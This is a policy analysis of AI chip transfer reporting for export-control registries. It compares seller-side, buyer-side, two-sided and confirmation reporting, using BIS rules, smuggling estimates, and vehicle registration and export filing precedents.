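# Who should report a transfer of AI chips: the seller, the buyer or both

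## What is a transfer report, and who could be made to file it?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The most common kind is the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses "AI chips" only for high-end data-centre products, so a phone's processor does not count, even if it runs some AI software.

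Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but chips have continued to reach them. One proposed remedy is the transfer report, which notifies an authority of which chips changed owner or location, when, and between whom. The authority enters these reports in a registry that lists chips by serial number and records who holds each one. In a sale, the transferor (ordinarily the seller) gives up the chips and the transferee (the buyer) receives them. A rule could require either or both of them to file. The choice determines who breaks the law when a transfer goes unreported, and how much an official can work out when one of the two lies.

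### One batch and its owners

In a hypothetical example, an American designer such as Nvidia has a factory abroad make 800 AI chips and sells them to a server maker, which puts them into 100 servers, eight to a server. A distributor in Singapore buys the servers and sells them to a cloud company in Malaysia, which installs them in a data centre and rents out computing time. Some years later, the cloud company upgrades and sells the old servers to a second-hand dealer, who splits the batch among a dozen buyers.

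By then each chip has been sold five times, and the designer was a party to only the first sale. The real trade works in much the same way. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, describe Nvidia selling to partner companies that assemble servers, sometimes with several layers of distributors and resellers between the partner and the end user. For large orders, though, the buyer, partner and Nvidia often negotiate together. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips* (October 2026) that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling.

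Exporters know less about who has their chips after each resale, partly because the law gives them a reason not to find out. An American exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations. Grunewald and Fist argue that this gives it an incentive to do minimal checking and to know as little as possible about who ends up with its chips. They think most smuggling happens further down the chain, after distributors have sold the chips.

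### Change of owner, change of place, change of possession

"Transfer" can mean a change of owner, possession or location. When the distributor's servers go to Malaysia, all three change together, so the word causes little trouble in simple cases. But if the cloud company moves 20 servers from one of its buildings to another, only the location changes. If it sells the whole batch to a bank and leases it back, the owner changes but the servers stay in their racks. If it lends ten servers to a university for a year, the university has possession but the cloud company still owns them.

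Grunewald and Fist drafted a reporting regulation that deals with this by defining two terms. A "location change" is any move from one physical address to another, even between buildings of the same company. An "ownership change" is a sale, a gift or a transfer between affiliated companies, whether or not the chip moves, and the definition expressly excludes loans and leases. The loan to the university would therefore count only as a location change, because the servers moved to a different address. If the university had instead taken over a locked cage of servers inside the cloud company's building, neither definition would apply.

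Existing American rules define a transfer differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, defines a "transfer (in-country)" as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, according to its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016). The locked cage seems to fall under that definition, but the sale to the bank seems not to, since the cloud company keeps using the servers as before. Renting out computing time over the internet is another case, in which the customer never holds a chip.

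The news site The Information uncovered a smuggling case, retold by Grunewald and Fist, that shows why these definitions matter. A company in eastern China ordered around 2,400 Nvidia H100 GPUs, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented data-centre space to house the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect. Some weeks later the chips went to China. The original order looked like an ordinary sale to a Malaysian firm. The forbidden step was the later shipment, which need not have involved a sale because an owner can move its own property. A rule that covered only changes of ownership could have missed it.

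### What a report has to contain

Under the Grunewald and Fist draft, the old owner files the transfer report and names the new owner, so the report identifies both parties. For each item, the report must give the serial number, the product name and export classification, and whether the owner has declared it lost. It must also give, for each item, the name and contact details of the new owner and of whoever owns or runs the new location, and the dates on which the transfer should begin and end.

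The serial number matters most. A report of "800 H100s" can be true but close to useless, because when a single H100 turns up in Shenzhen, nobody can tell whether it came from those 800. The report needs the accelerator's own number as well as the server's, since the server's number can't identify a chip that has been removed. Chinese retailers have advertised Chinese-made servers containing banned Nvidia chips, which suggests to Grunewald and Fist that smugglers bring in loose cards and modules as well as whole machines. Because labels can also come off, the draft specifies the most tamper-resistant identifier that a person can inspect on the device. Sastry and colleagues would add a physical identifier during production, and mention a technique for fingerprinting the device itself, but they consider it an open question whether this can be done cheaply without damaging the chip.

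Dates put the reports in order, which matters when a dealer buys and resells the same servers within a week. The report has to give the servers' location separately because an inspector can't work it out from the owner's registered office.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that tracks each chip from manufacture, recording its owners, declared use and transfers. Each transfer report changes the chip's recorded holder. If the chip went missing or turned up somewhere forbidden, officials would question the last recorded holder first. Similar registries already exist for cars, company shares and fissile material, as Asterisk's *how we can regulate ai* points out.

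A registry would also let inspectors check whether a company still has the chips it acquired. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, draws on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. The suspicion that some went to China remains unproven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. With chip-level records, an inspector could at least list the serial numbers that should be on site and ask Megaspeed to account for each missing chip.

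A registry alone cannot show whether a chip stayed put or left without a report, because the entry looks the same in both cases.

### How many chips go astray

Governments want these reports because of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a place or user the rules forbid. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) says it is "indisputable" that diversion happens, though its exact volume is unknown. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach users in China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

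Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. The range is wide because their main calculation multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of vendors selling banned chips (38 to 150) and the chips each sells in a month (17 to 1,000). These inputs come from press reports and online listings, some of them probably fake. Over a year, the lowest values give under 8,000 chips and the highest give 1.8 million. The simulation draws values from between these extremes, then allows for a second route through sham cloud companies. Grunewald and Fist describe the result as an extrapolation from known cases, meant to help set priorities.

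Tavenner cites a later estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's median estimate for the same two years is similar, at 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range from 211,000 to 1.086 million. Epoch AI also gives a total of 660,000, which is the same estimate converted into the equivalent number of H100s, since newer models have more computing power than an H100.

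Most of the remaining uncertainty is about undetected diversion. The cases Epoch AI lists, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism, add up to about 157,000 diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI thinks detected cases could make up anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of all diversion, with a middle guess of 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 196,000 chips at an 80 percent detection rate and nearly 1.6 million at 10 percent. The evidence is too weak to choose between these totals with confidence.

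BIS is poorly placed to track chip transfers through its own inspections. In mid-2025, Grunewald and Fist counted six of its export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Reports would at least give those officers a list to check against, and BIS has begun to ask for some. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it treats as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The rule exempts chips destined for American-headquartered companies in those countries, provided certain reporting conditions are met.

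### Four ways to place the duty

In the earlier example, where the Singaporean distributor sells 100 servers to the Malaysian cloud company, the law might require someone to report the sale to the registry.

The law could require only the seller to report. The distributor would file the report, perhaps from the packing list, and the cloud company would not have to file anything. Grunewald and Fist's draft does this by making the owner before the transfer responsible. Sastry and colleagues likewise describe producers, sellers and resellers reporting transfers to a ledger.

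A rule could instead require only the buyer to file, so the cloud company would report once it has the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes close to this. It would have chip owners or data-centre operators register their chips and where they are, with the registry updated at each sale. The duty would then fall on whoever currently has the chips.

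These are both forms of one-sided reporting. Under two-sided reporting, the distributor and the cloud company would each report the sale from their own books, without seeing the other's report. Officials could then check whether the registry has both reports and whether they agree, a step known as matching.

In the last arrangement, one party files the report and the other confirms it. The distributor enters the sale, the registry notifies the cloud company, and the cloud company accepts or disputes the entry. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, treats this as the minimum a chip register should require, because a seller could otherwise claim to have transferred chips it still had. Alternatively, the buyer could file and the seller confirm.

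Like two-sided reporting, confirmation requires both parties to act, but the second party sees the first party's figures before responding. Suppose the distributor sells 100 servers but enters 90. A cloud company filing its own report from its delivery records would enter 100, and the two reports would disagree. A clerk asked to confirm "90 servers" might check those records, or might click "accept" without checking. The advantage of confirmation is that only one company has to enter 800 serial numbers.

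All four arrangements assume that a transfer has two parties, but some transfers have only one. When the cloud company moves servers between its own buildings, it is both sender and recipient, so a second account could only come from an outsider, such as the operator of the building where the servers arrive. For systems that verify chips' locations, CSET recommends that a single body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however often it changes hands. That body would still have to learn of each sale from someone, and the seller and the buyer are the first to know.

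## Whom do today's rules and proposals make responsible?

Almost every reporting rule now in force puts the duty on the party sending the goods. Proposals for enforcing American export controls mostly put it on the seller too, while those written with an international agreement in mind tend to put it on whoever has the chips. None of them requires the seller and the buyer to report the same transfer separately.

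### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026, but its terms may still change because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's licensing exemption for American-headquartered companies in the five higher-risk countries applies only if "the exporter, reexporter, or transferor" reports the transaction, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

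Exporters, reexporters and transferors are all sending parties. An exporter sends chips out of the United States, a reexporter sends them from one foreign country to another, and a transferor passes them to a new user, or puts them to a new use, within a single foreign country.

Suppose the Malaysian cloud company from the earlier example belongs to an American group. When the Singaporean distributor ships it 100 servers, the distributor is the reexporter and has to report. The cloud company doesn't have to, although the exemption depends on who owns the cloud company, and the distributor can learn that only by asking or looking it up.

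If the cloud company later sells ten of the servers to another American-owned firm in Kuala Lumpur, it becomes the transferor and has to report the sale. If the buyer is Malaysian-owned, the exemption does not apply and the cloud company needs a licence. If the company only moves the servers to another of its buildings in Malaysia and keeps using them as before, the move is not a transfer under BIS's definition, so it apparently has nothing to report.

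A chain of sales can produce several reports. Singapore is also one of the five countries, so the server maker might file a report when it ships to the distributor, and the distributor might file another when it ships to Malaysia. The distributor would appear in both reports, first as recipient and then as sender, but BIS would still have only one account of each leg of the journey.

Using the exemption triggers the duty to report. A distributor that has a licence for the shipment doesn't need the exemption, and BIS will have learned of the planned sale from the licence application. A distributor that ships with neither a licence nor a report has presumably made an unlicensed shipment, since the exemption applies only when the sender meets the reporting requirements. BIS publishes its instructions for these reports online under the heading "Exclusion Note Submission" and warns that they may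 change.

The same rule also puts a duty on companies that already have chips, though the duty is to get permission, not to report. A sender now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. If the cloud company's 800 chips were H100s, renting all of them to a Chinese firm would just cross it. Splitting the chips between two sites might not help, because the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that are linked and work as one.

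The data centre's customers can change after the sale, when the seller can no longer control who they are. BIS then requires the centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, to obtain the licence, even if the company with the chips took no part in the original export. A data centre that was already serving such customers when the rule came out has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to keep serving them.

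BIS therefore already claims authority over a foreign company that bought its servers from a local dealer and has never dealt with an American exporter. The claim may be hard to enforce, and Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". Still, a rule that made buyers report would not be the first to put a duty on them. Unlike the existing duty, it would apply whenever a buyer received chips, whatever the buyer planned to do with them.

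### Older reports to BIS

BIS had been collecting reports on sensitive goods for decades before it restricted AI chips. BIS's *Part 743*, the part of the export regulations on special reporting, contained these four duties among others in December 2025, before the new rule amended it:

| Goods | Who files | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips made for an "authorised" designer | Chip factory | No minimum number | 30 days after each quarter |
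| High-performance computers going to certain countries ("Computer Tier 3") | Exporter | Computing power above a set level | End of the month after the export |
| Thermal cameras going to certain countries without an individual licence | Exporter | More than 100 cameras | One month after each half-year |
| Items on a "Sensitive List", exported under certain licence exceptions | Exporter | No minimum number | About one month after each half-year |

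The first of these is the only one written for AI chips. It covers a chip's first sale, from the factory that made it to the company that designed it. Each quarter the factory tells BIS who the designer is, which products it sold to the designer and how many of each. It also attaches a form with the results of its checks on the end user. The report gives quantities but no serial numbers, so BIS could learn from it that 800 chips of some model left the factory, but nobody could use it to trace a particular chip found in Shenzhen.

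The buyer also contributes to this report. WilmerHale's alert *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that a designer can count as "authorised" only if it agrees to give the factory the relevant information, which the factory then reports to BIS. The designer must also have its headquarters in Taiwan or a close American ally, and no parent company in China or certain other countries. Since April 2026, it has also had to file an application to qualify.

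The designer and the factory both supply facts, but BIS receives only one report, from the factory. If the designer misdescribes its customer on the form, the factory will probably pass the mistake on, and BIS will have no separate statement from the designer to compare with the factory's. The factory may catch some errors before it files, since it has its own records of what it made and sold, but it is much less likely to know where the chips go next.

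The factory doesn't have to report sales to authorised designers that are also on BIS's "approved" list. WilmerHale describe the approved companies as those BIS considers a low diversion risk. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is to watch for suspicious designers. It would be a problem for a registry, which has to record every chip from the start, because a chip sold by a trustworthy designer can still be diverted when it is later resold.

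The report on high-performance computers is a better model for tracing individual machines. The exporter must give the end user's name and contact details, the export date, and the quantities by model and serial number. It must also name the carrier and give the number of the air waybill or bill of lading, the documents that travel with a shipment. For sales to China that have a Chinese end-user certificate, it must add the certificate's number. The exporter signs to certify that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

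An investigator can use the carrier and certificate details to check the exporter's report against other records. If an exporter reports 100 servers and the waybill lists 60, the investigator can ask why. But if the exporter never files a report, BIS has no waybill number to follow up, and nothing in this section of the regulations requires the buyer to write to BIS independently.

The report on thermal cameras must also include serial numbers, where the cameras have them. It is a poor guide to where the cameras are now because the reporting period is long. A company that exports 200 cameras on 2 January has until 31 July to report them.

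The exporter bears all of these older duties except the chip factory's, so they mostly end at the first foreign buyer. The section on Sensitive List items expressly excludes reexports. It serves the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control arrangement among 42 countries, and requires reports to give the number of units and the destination country but not the buyer's name. If an American company sent chips to a Singaporean distributor under rules like these, BIS would learn about that shipment but not about the sale to Malaysia or the dealer's later sales.

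BIS takes its data on conventional arms exports from the electronic export declarations that exporters already file, so it doesn't ask them for an extra report. A chip registry could do the same for a chip's first export from the United States if the declarations included serial numbers. It would need another source for sales between foreign companies, where Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens.

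### Malaysia's permits and a bill in Congress

Countries that chips pass through can also make rules. In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American high-performance AI chips from the country, or shipping them through it, would need a permit. It also noted that Malaysian law requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they have reason to suspect misuse.

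Malaysia's permit rule also puts the duty on the sender, but on a different one, the company shipping the chips out of Malaysia. In the case of the 2,400 H100s bought through a Malaysian shell company, the sale to the shell company would not have required a permit, because the chips were coming into Malaysia. The later shipment to China would have required one. The rule therefore covers the forbidden step, but the company that has to apply for the permit is the smuggler. Nobody on the Chinese side has to tell Malaysia that the chips arrived.

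The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. As introduced, it would also require companies with an export licence or similar authorisation to report promptly to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its approved location, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The bill was still not law in December 2026, when it came up in talks over the annual defence bill.

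This would be a duty to report suspected diversion, not every transfer. An exporter would not have to report a normal resale that the rules allowed. Nor would it have to report a diversion it never heard of, which gives it another reason not to ask. The location check is meant to make it harder for exporters to remain unaware of diversion. The original bill would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it, and require licence holders to supply the information. That record would have been close to a registry, but the licence holder would have remained responsible for reporting on a chip after selling it, perhaps two or three sales later.

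### A duty on every previous owner

Grunewald and Fist's draft regulation, from June 2025, would make "the owner prior to the transfer" responsible for reporting once transfers exceeded 100 items in three months. So the server maker would report its sale to the distributor, the distributor its sale to the cloud company, and the cloud company its sale to the dealer years later. The older BIS reports cover only exports from the United States or, in the chip factory's case, a chip's first sale. The draft would also cover later sales between foreign companies.

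The draft is written in the form of a BIS regulation and numbered section 743.7. BIS would have to renumber it, because it has used that number since September 2024 for reports on a type of transistor technology. The figure of 100 has a precedent in the same part of the regulations, in the reports on thermal cameras. But the camera rule applies to a single kind of transaction by an exporter, while the draft would apply to every later owner and would also cover moves without a sale.

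A threshold like this needs a clear definition of an item. The distributor's sale to the cloud company involves 100 servers containing 800 accelerators. The sale is far over the threshold if each accelerator counts as an item, but if each server does, it is exactly 100 items and so not "more than 100". The distributor could then leave $20 million or more of AI chips unreported without breaking the rule.

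Whether a transfer must be reported also depends on whose transfers are added together. At the end of the example, the second-hand dealer splits the 800 chips among a dozen buyers, about 67 chips each. If the count covers everything the dealer sells in three months, the dealer has to report. If it covers each buyer separately, none of the sales reaches the threshold, and the registry still lists the dealer as the last recorded holder of all 800 chips.

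The draft regulation and the main text of Grunewald and Fist's paper differ on who should file. Under the main text, whoever initiates the transaction would file. In many sales that would be the buyer, since it places the order. In the shell-company case, the Chinese firm began by approaching a broker, and it is hard to say whether the firm, the broker or the shell company "initiated" the purchase. Under the draft regulation, the company that owned the chips before the shell company did would file.

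Only the regulation would be binding, and its wording is also easier to apply. An official can usually find out who owned a server last month from an invoice or the registry itself. Finding out who initiated a deal could mean reading months of emails, and each party would have an incentive to say the other did it.

The previous owner is also easy to identify in transfers that aren't ordinary sales. If the cloud company sells its servers to a bank and leases them back, it reports as the old owner. If it lends a university enough servers to pass the threshold, it reports the change of location, as the owner both before and after the move. Neither the bank nor the university would have to file.

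### A duty on whoever has the chips

Other proposals aim to verify rules about training large AI models. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* argues for monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips. An inspector checking an international agreement mainly wants to know how many chips each company or country has, however it got them, whereas an export-control official wants to know whether a particular sale was legal.

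If the aim is to track the stock of chips, the obvious party to report is whoever has them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes roughly this approach and would have chip owners or data-centre operators register the chips. Under such a rule, the Malaysian cloud company would add the 100 servers to its entry after delivery. The distributor should remove the same 100 servers from its own entry at about the same time, but this inventory update would not have to include anything about the buyer.

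"Owners or operators" can also mean two different companies. After the sale and leaseback, the bank owns the servers and the cloud company operates them. Both could register the same 800 chips, and an authority could compare their entries to help check whether the chips exist and where they are. But this wouldn't be two-sided reporting of a transfer between the distributor and the cloud company, because the distributor wouldn't be involved.

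Sastry and colleagues' ledger looks more like Grunewald and Fist's draft, with producers, sellers and resellers reporting transfers. Since all three are suppliers, the more natural reading is that each reports the chips it passes on. But resellers also buy chips, so a broader reading could have them report their purchases too. A sale from one reseller to another could then produce two reports, one from each side, while a sale from a reseller to a cloud company that kept the chips would produce only one.

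The proposal that comes closest to involving both parties is in the LessWrong post on a coordination body for compute. It would require the recipient to confirm a transfer before the register changes. But if a distributor sold chips to a cloud company and didn't enter the sale, the cloud company would have nothing to confirm. The registry would then learn of the sale only if the cloud company had its own duty to report it.

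## What does a duty on the seller catch and miss?

A seller knows what it sold and has the invoice to prove it, so it is an obvious party to ask for a report. It also helps that very few companies make the first sales of AI chips. Grunewald and Fist put Nvidia's market share at 80 to 95 percent, and all the evidence of smuggling they had found by June 2025 involved Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips reported every sale, an authority would know where nearly every chip of interest started out.

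Further down the chain, there are often fewer sellers than buyers. When the second-hand dealer in the earlier example splits its servers among a dozen buyers, a duty on sellers requires only the dealer to know the rule, while a duty on buyers requires all twelve to know it, including some that may never have bought an AI chip before.

Filing shouldn't be much work for a large seller. Grunewald and Fist expect larger sellers to have most of the information already and to automate their reports, while small distributors sell few enough chips to report by hand. Exporters of high-performance computers already have to give serial numbers to BIS.

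Sellers also have something to lose, because a distributor needs Nvidia or a server maker to keep supplying it with chips. If it failed to report, BIS could put it on the Entity List, which names companies that others generally need a licence to supply, and advise Nvidia to cut it off. Grunewald and Fist think Nvidia could afford to do this, because American demand is strong enough for it to sell the chips at home. The threat of losing supply gives BIS some power over a distributor that would be hard to punish directly, such as a Singaporean company with no American office.

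### One owner at a time

These arguments are strongest for the designer. It sells large batches to a few partners it knows well and gains nothing by hiding a sale. Its report would put all 800 serial numbers in the registry under the server maker's name.

The server maker is also likely to file, since it can't build its servers without the designer's chips. But its sales staff may want a deal more than its compliance department does. Grunewald and Fist repeat a smuggler's claim to have acquired thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives. Supermicro has said that it follows all American export control requirements. A report on such a sale could truthfully name the company that placed the order, but the salesperson might not know, or might prefer not to know, who was behind that company.

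The distributor has the same problem. A truthful report on the 2,400 H100s would have named the Malaysian shell company and its rented data-centre space. Grunewald and Fist note that anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years.

The report would still have been useful, because BIS would have learned that an unknown company had just received $120 million of chips and could have sent someone to check on the chips before they left. Seller reports can also reveal a pattern that no single seller can see. Most of the Chinese chip dealers journalists interviewed said they worked with several distributors. If a front company buys 300 chips from each of eight distributors, each distributor sees a modest order, but the registry shows 2,400 chips going to one address.

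The duty next falls on the cloud company, and it fails if that company is a front for smugglers. As the owner before the transfer, the company would have to report its own crime when it ships the servers to China. It can stay silent, leaving the servers listed in Malaysia, or report a sale to another invented company. Smugglers already lie on paperwork. Some have labelled chips as tea or toys, and in January 2025 Singapore arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million of AI servers.

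A company set up for one order has little reason to fear losing supplies. Officials who went to question it might find only a rented office, and if they went back to the distributor, it could show them a truthful report of the sale.

A real cloud company has more to lose, and so does an honest second-hand dealer. But the dealer buys from cloud companies, so Nvidia can't simply cut off its supply, and the dealer may never have heard of the rule. If it forgets to file, the registry will look the same as if it were a smuggler. Seller reporting is therefore less reliable further down the chain, where most smuggling probably happens.

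### Why people report selling a car

Car registries deal with millions of private sellers who have no supplier that could cut them off. The registries get many of these sellers to report the sale by leaving them exposed to the car's fines or charges until the authority learns of it.

California's *Vehicle Code section 5900*, as published by Public.Law, requires an owner who sells a vehicle and hands it over to notify the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within five calendar days. The notice must give the date, the names and addresses of both parties and a description of the vehicle. According to the DMV's manual, the department can't update the record if the notice lacks the transfer date.

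Vehicle sellers in California have an incentive to report a sale because doing so releases them from liability. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Transfer and Release of Liability*, once the DMV has the notice, the buyer becomes responsible for parking violations, traffic violations and civil litigation arising after the sale. If the buyer later gets a parking ticket and the unpaid ticket reaches the seller, the agency handling it checks with the DMV and cancels it for the seller. Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 40210*, a seller who didn't file must pay or contest the ticket, or prove within 15 days that the sale came first.

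A seller's notice to the California DMV doesn't complete a vehicle transfer. The DMV permanently updates the record only when the new owner completes the transfer requirements and pays the fees. According to the *California Driver's Handbook*, the buyer has ten days to transfer ownership.

In the UK, the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency records each vehicle's "keeper", the person responsible for it, who may not be its owner. *The Road Vehicles (Registration and Licensing) Regulations 2002*, as they stood in March 2015, required the registered keeper to tell the authorities the new keeper's name and address and the date of the sale "forthwith", but set no number of days. The seller had to declare that the date was correct, but had to vouch for the name and address only "to the best of his knowledge". Similarly, a chip seller knows when it handed over the servers, but may have only the buyer's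 word for who the buyer is.

British vehicle sellers have similar reasons to report a sale. Under *Exceptions to section 31A*, a provision of UK vehicle tax law, a former keeper who is still registered for an untaxed vehicle can avoid the offence if they gave the required notice. Former keepers who receive someone else's fines can send back a copy of the DVLA's letter confirming the sale, according to the government guidance *Driving fines and letters when you do not own the vehicle*. DVLA (2021) also promised sellers who used its online service an automatic refund of vehicle tax for any full months remaining.

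Many sellers still don't file, or at least the DVLA has no record that they did. Department for Transport's *Motor Vehicles* (2014), an answer to a question in Parliament, gives the number of enforcement letters the DVLA sent over missing notices, shown here to the nearest thousand:

| Financial year | Letters | Court summonses | Successful prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | 221,000 | 43,000 | 34,000 |
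| 2010–11 | 187,000 | 48,000 | 40,000 |
| 2011–12 | 177,000 | 55,000 | 45,000 |
| 2012–13 | 150,000 | 43,000 | 38,000 |
| 2013–14 | 150,000 | 36,000 | 28,000 |

In a reply to a freedom of information request, DVLA (2015) counted 452,680 notices between January 2012 and December 2014. About 124,000 were settled before any summons, and about 89,000 led to a summons. The reply doesn't give outcomes for the rest, which are more than half the total. A notice doesn't prove that a seller failed to file. The reply also omits the number of vehicles that changed hands, so these figures don't give a rate.

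The DVLA sent these letters when someone applied to become the keeper of a vehicle and the old keeper had not reported the change. This check missed any transfer that neither the buyer nor the seller reported. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked what proportion of drivers had failed to report a change of keeper over the previous five years. The Department for Transport's answer, *Motor Vehicles* (2025), was that the number of people who had failed to do so was "not available".

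According to the same answer, the DVLA could contact and trace the keepers of 49.3 million of the 52.9 million vehicles in its database. This is weak evidence of whether sellers file, because someone who sold a car and never reported it may still live at the address on the register and be easy to contact. Of the other vehicles, about 2.9 million were in the motor trade, where a vehicle can legally have no registered keeper. If a chip registry copied that exemption, it would lose track of chips while distributors and dealers had them.

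Honest chip sellers would probably report their sales if doing so released them from responsibility for the chips. Until the distributor reported its sale, officials would expect it to account for 100 servers it no longer had. Even a small dealer might report a sale to avoid that.

A car's old keeper soon hears about an unreported sale because traffic wardens and cameras read number plates, but GPUs in a server room get no such routine checks. The authority would have to set up its own, for instance by inspecting sites or making each recorded holder account for its chips once a year. A refundable deposit could imitate the vehicle tax refund, but the H100s in the Malaysian case cost about $50,000 each, so a small deposit wouldn't deter a smuggler.

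Releasing sellers from responsibility for chips they report as sold can also reward false reports. A distributor that had secretly sold servers to China could name a sham buyer in Malaysia and no longer be responsible for them. This becomes easier the more readily the authority accepts a seller's word.

### When the buyer arranges the shipment

American export filing shows how a single responsible filer can know very little. For most exports of goods worth more than $2,500, someone in the United States has to submit a record called Electronic Export Information, usually before the goods leave. *General Requirements*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, bars carriers from loading cargo until they have proof of the filing or a valid reason for its absence, so an honest exporter can't easily forget to file.

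In an ordinary export, the American seller files the export record or hires an agent to do it. Sometimes the foreign buyer wants to arrange the transport and appoints its own American agent, who files the record instead. This is called a routed export transaction. The Census Bureau's *Understanding Routed Export Transactions* (2016) gives the example of an American who sells two paintings to a buyer in Italy. The buyer tells the seller to send them to an agent in Florida, who files the record and ships them to Italy.

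Suppose the server maker in the earlier example is in California and the Singaporean distributor sends a freight forwarder to collect the 100 servers. eCFR's *Appendix C to Part 30* divides the export information between the server maker and the forwarder. The server maker tells the forwarder what the goods are, how many there are, what they are worth and how the export rules classify them. The forwarder adds the destination country, the carrier, the export date and the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the shipment.

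The government gets one record containing facts from two parties, but they mostly supply different facts, so officials have little to compare. The forwarder must copy the seller's facts exactly. If the seller asks, the forwarder must show it those facts, the export date, the filing number and the forwarder's own details. The forwarder doesn't have to show the seller the consignee or the destination country, so the seller has no guaranteed way to check them.

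The duty to get an export licence can also move from the seller to the buyer's side. BIS amended its rules in 2000 so that every transaction had a party clearly responsible for licensing, according to the text on govinfo. That party is normally the American seller, according to BIS's *Responsibilities of parties to the transaction*, but if the foreign buyer accepts the responsibility in writing, its American agent becomes the exporter instead. A freight forwarder acting as that agent might then have to decide whether 800 AI chips need a licence, relying on the server maker for the technical details and on the distributor for the destination.

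BIS requires the seller to pass on anything it knows will affect the licensing decision, but the seller and the forwarder may not know that the destination is false. The filing rules excuse a filer who can show that it reasonably relied on information from other responsible parties. If the distributor lied convincingly, the server maker and the forwarder might both have complied with the rules.

The Census Bureau's *Combating the Fear of Routed Export Transactions* (2017) advises sellers to ask to file the export record themselves if they can. Filing gives the seller more control over the record, but the seller still has to take the buyer's word for where the goods will end up.

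The rules can also require a company that sold nothing to file. If a foreign company brings goods into the United States, stores them and then exports them unchanged, the customs broker or warehouse operator may have to take the seller's place. Five commenters on the Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations (FTR)* (2025) objected that these brokers and operators might lack full knowledge of the goods or the export controls on them. The bureau agreed that they might lack information and clarified that they could get it from others, but it refused to let operators of foreign trade zones (special customs areas near ports) opt out of the role. It also agreed that the rules on routed exports needed changing and said it was working on this with BIS, which had proposed its own clarification in 2014.

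A chip registry that relied on sellers would have the same problem. If the cloud company sent a truck to the distributor's warehouse, the distributor could truthfully report handing over 100 servers to a customer who gave an address in Malaysia, without knowing whether the truck went there. The foreign buyer usually knows most about where the goods are going, but in a routed export it has to appoint an agent in the United States to file the American record.

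## What does a duty on the buyer catch and miss?

After a sale, the buyer has the chips. The cloud company in Malaysia knows which building and rack each of its 800 chips is in, while the distributor may know only the delivery address. An inspector can visit the building and read the serial numbers. The buyer is also likely to be around longer. A distributor may have closed by the time anyone asks about a sale from three years ago, but somebody must still be paying for a working data centre's building and power.

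*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a register of the AI chips in large clusters. The register would list their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Member countries would have to avoid spreading chips over so many sites that nobody could monitor them all.

The draft treaty would also count a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise proposes verified decommissioning, so that nobody can quietly resell chips reported as broken. A rule that covered only sales would not require a report when a chip was scrapped, so the cloud company could write off 50 chips as broken and sell them for cash.

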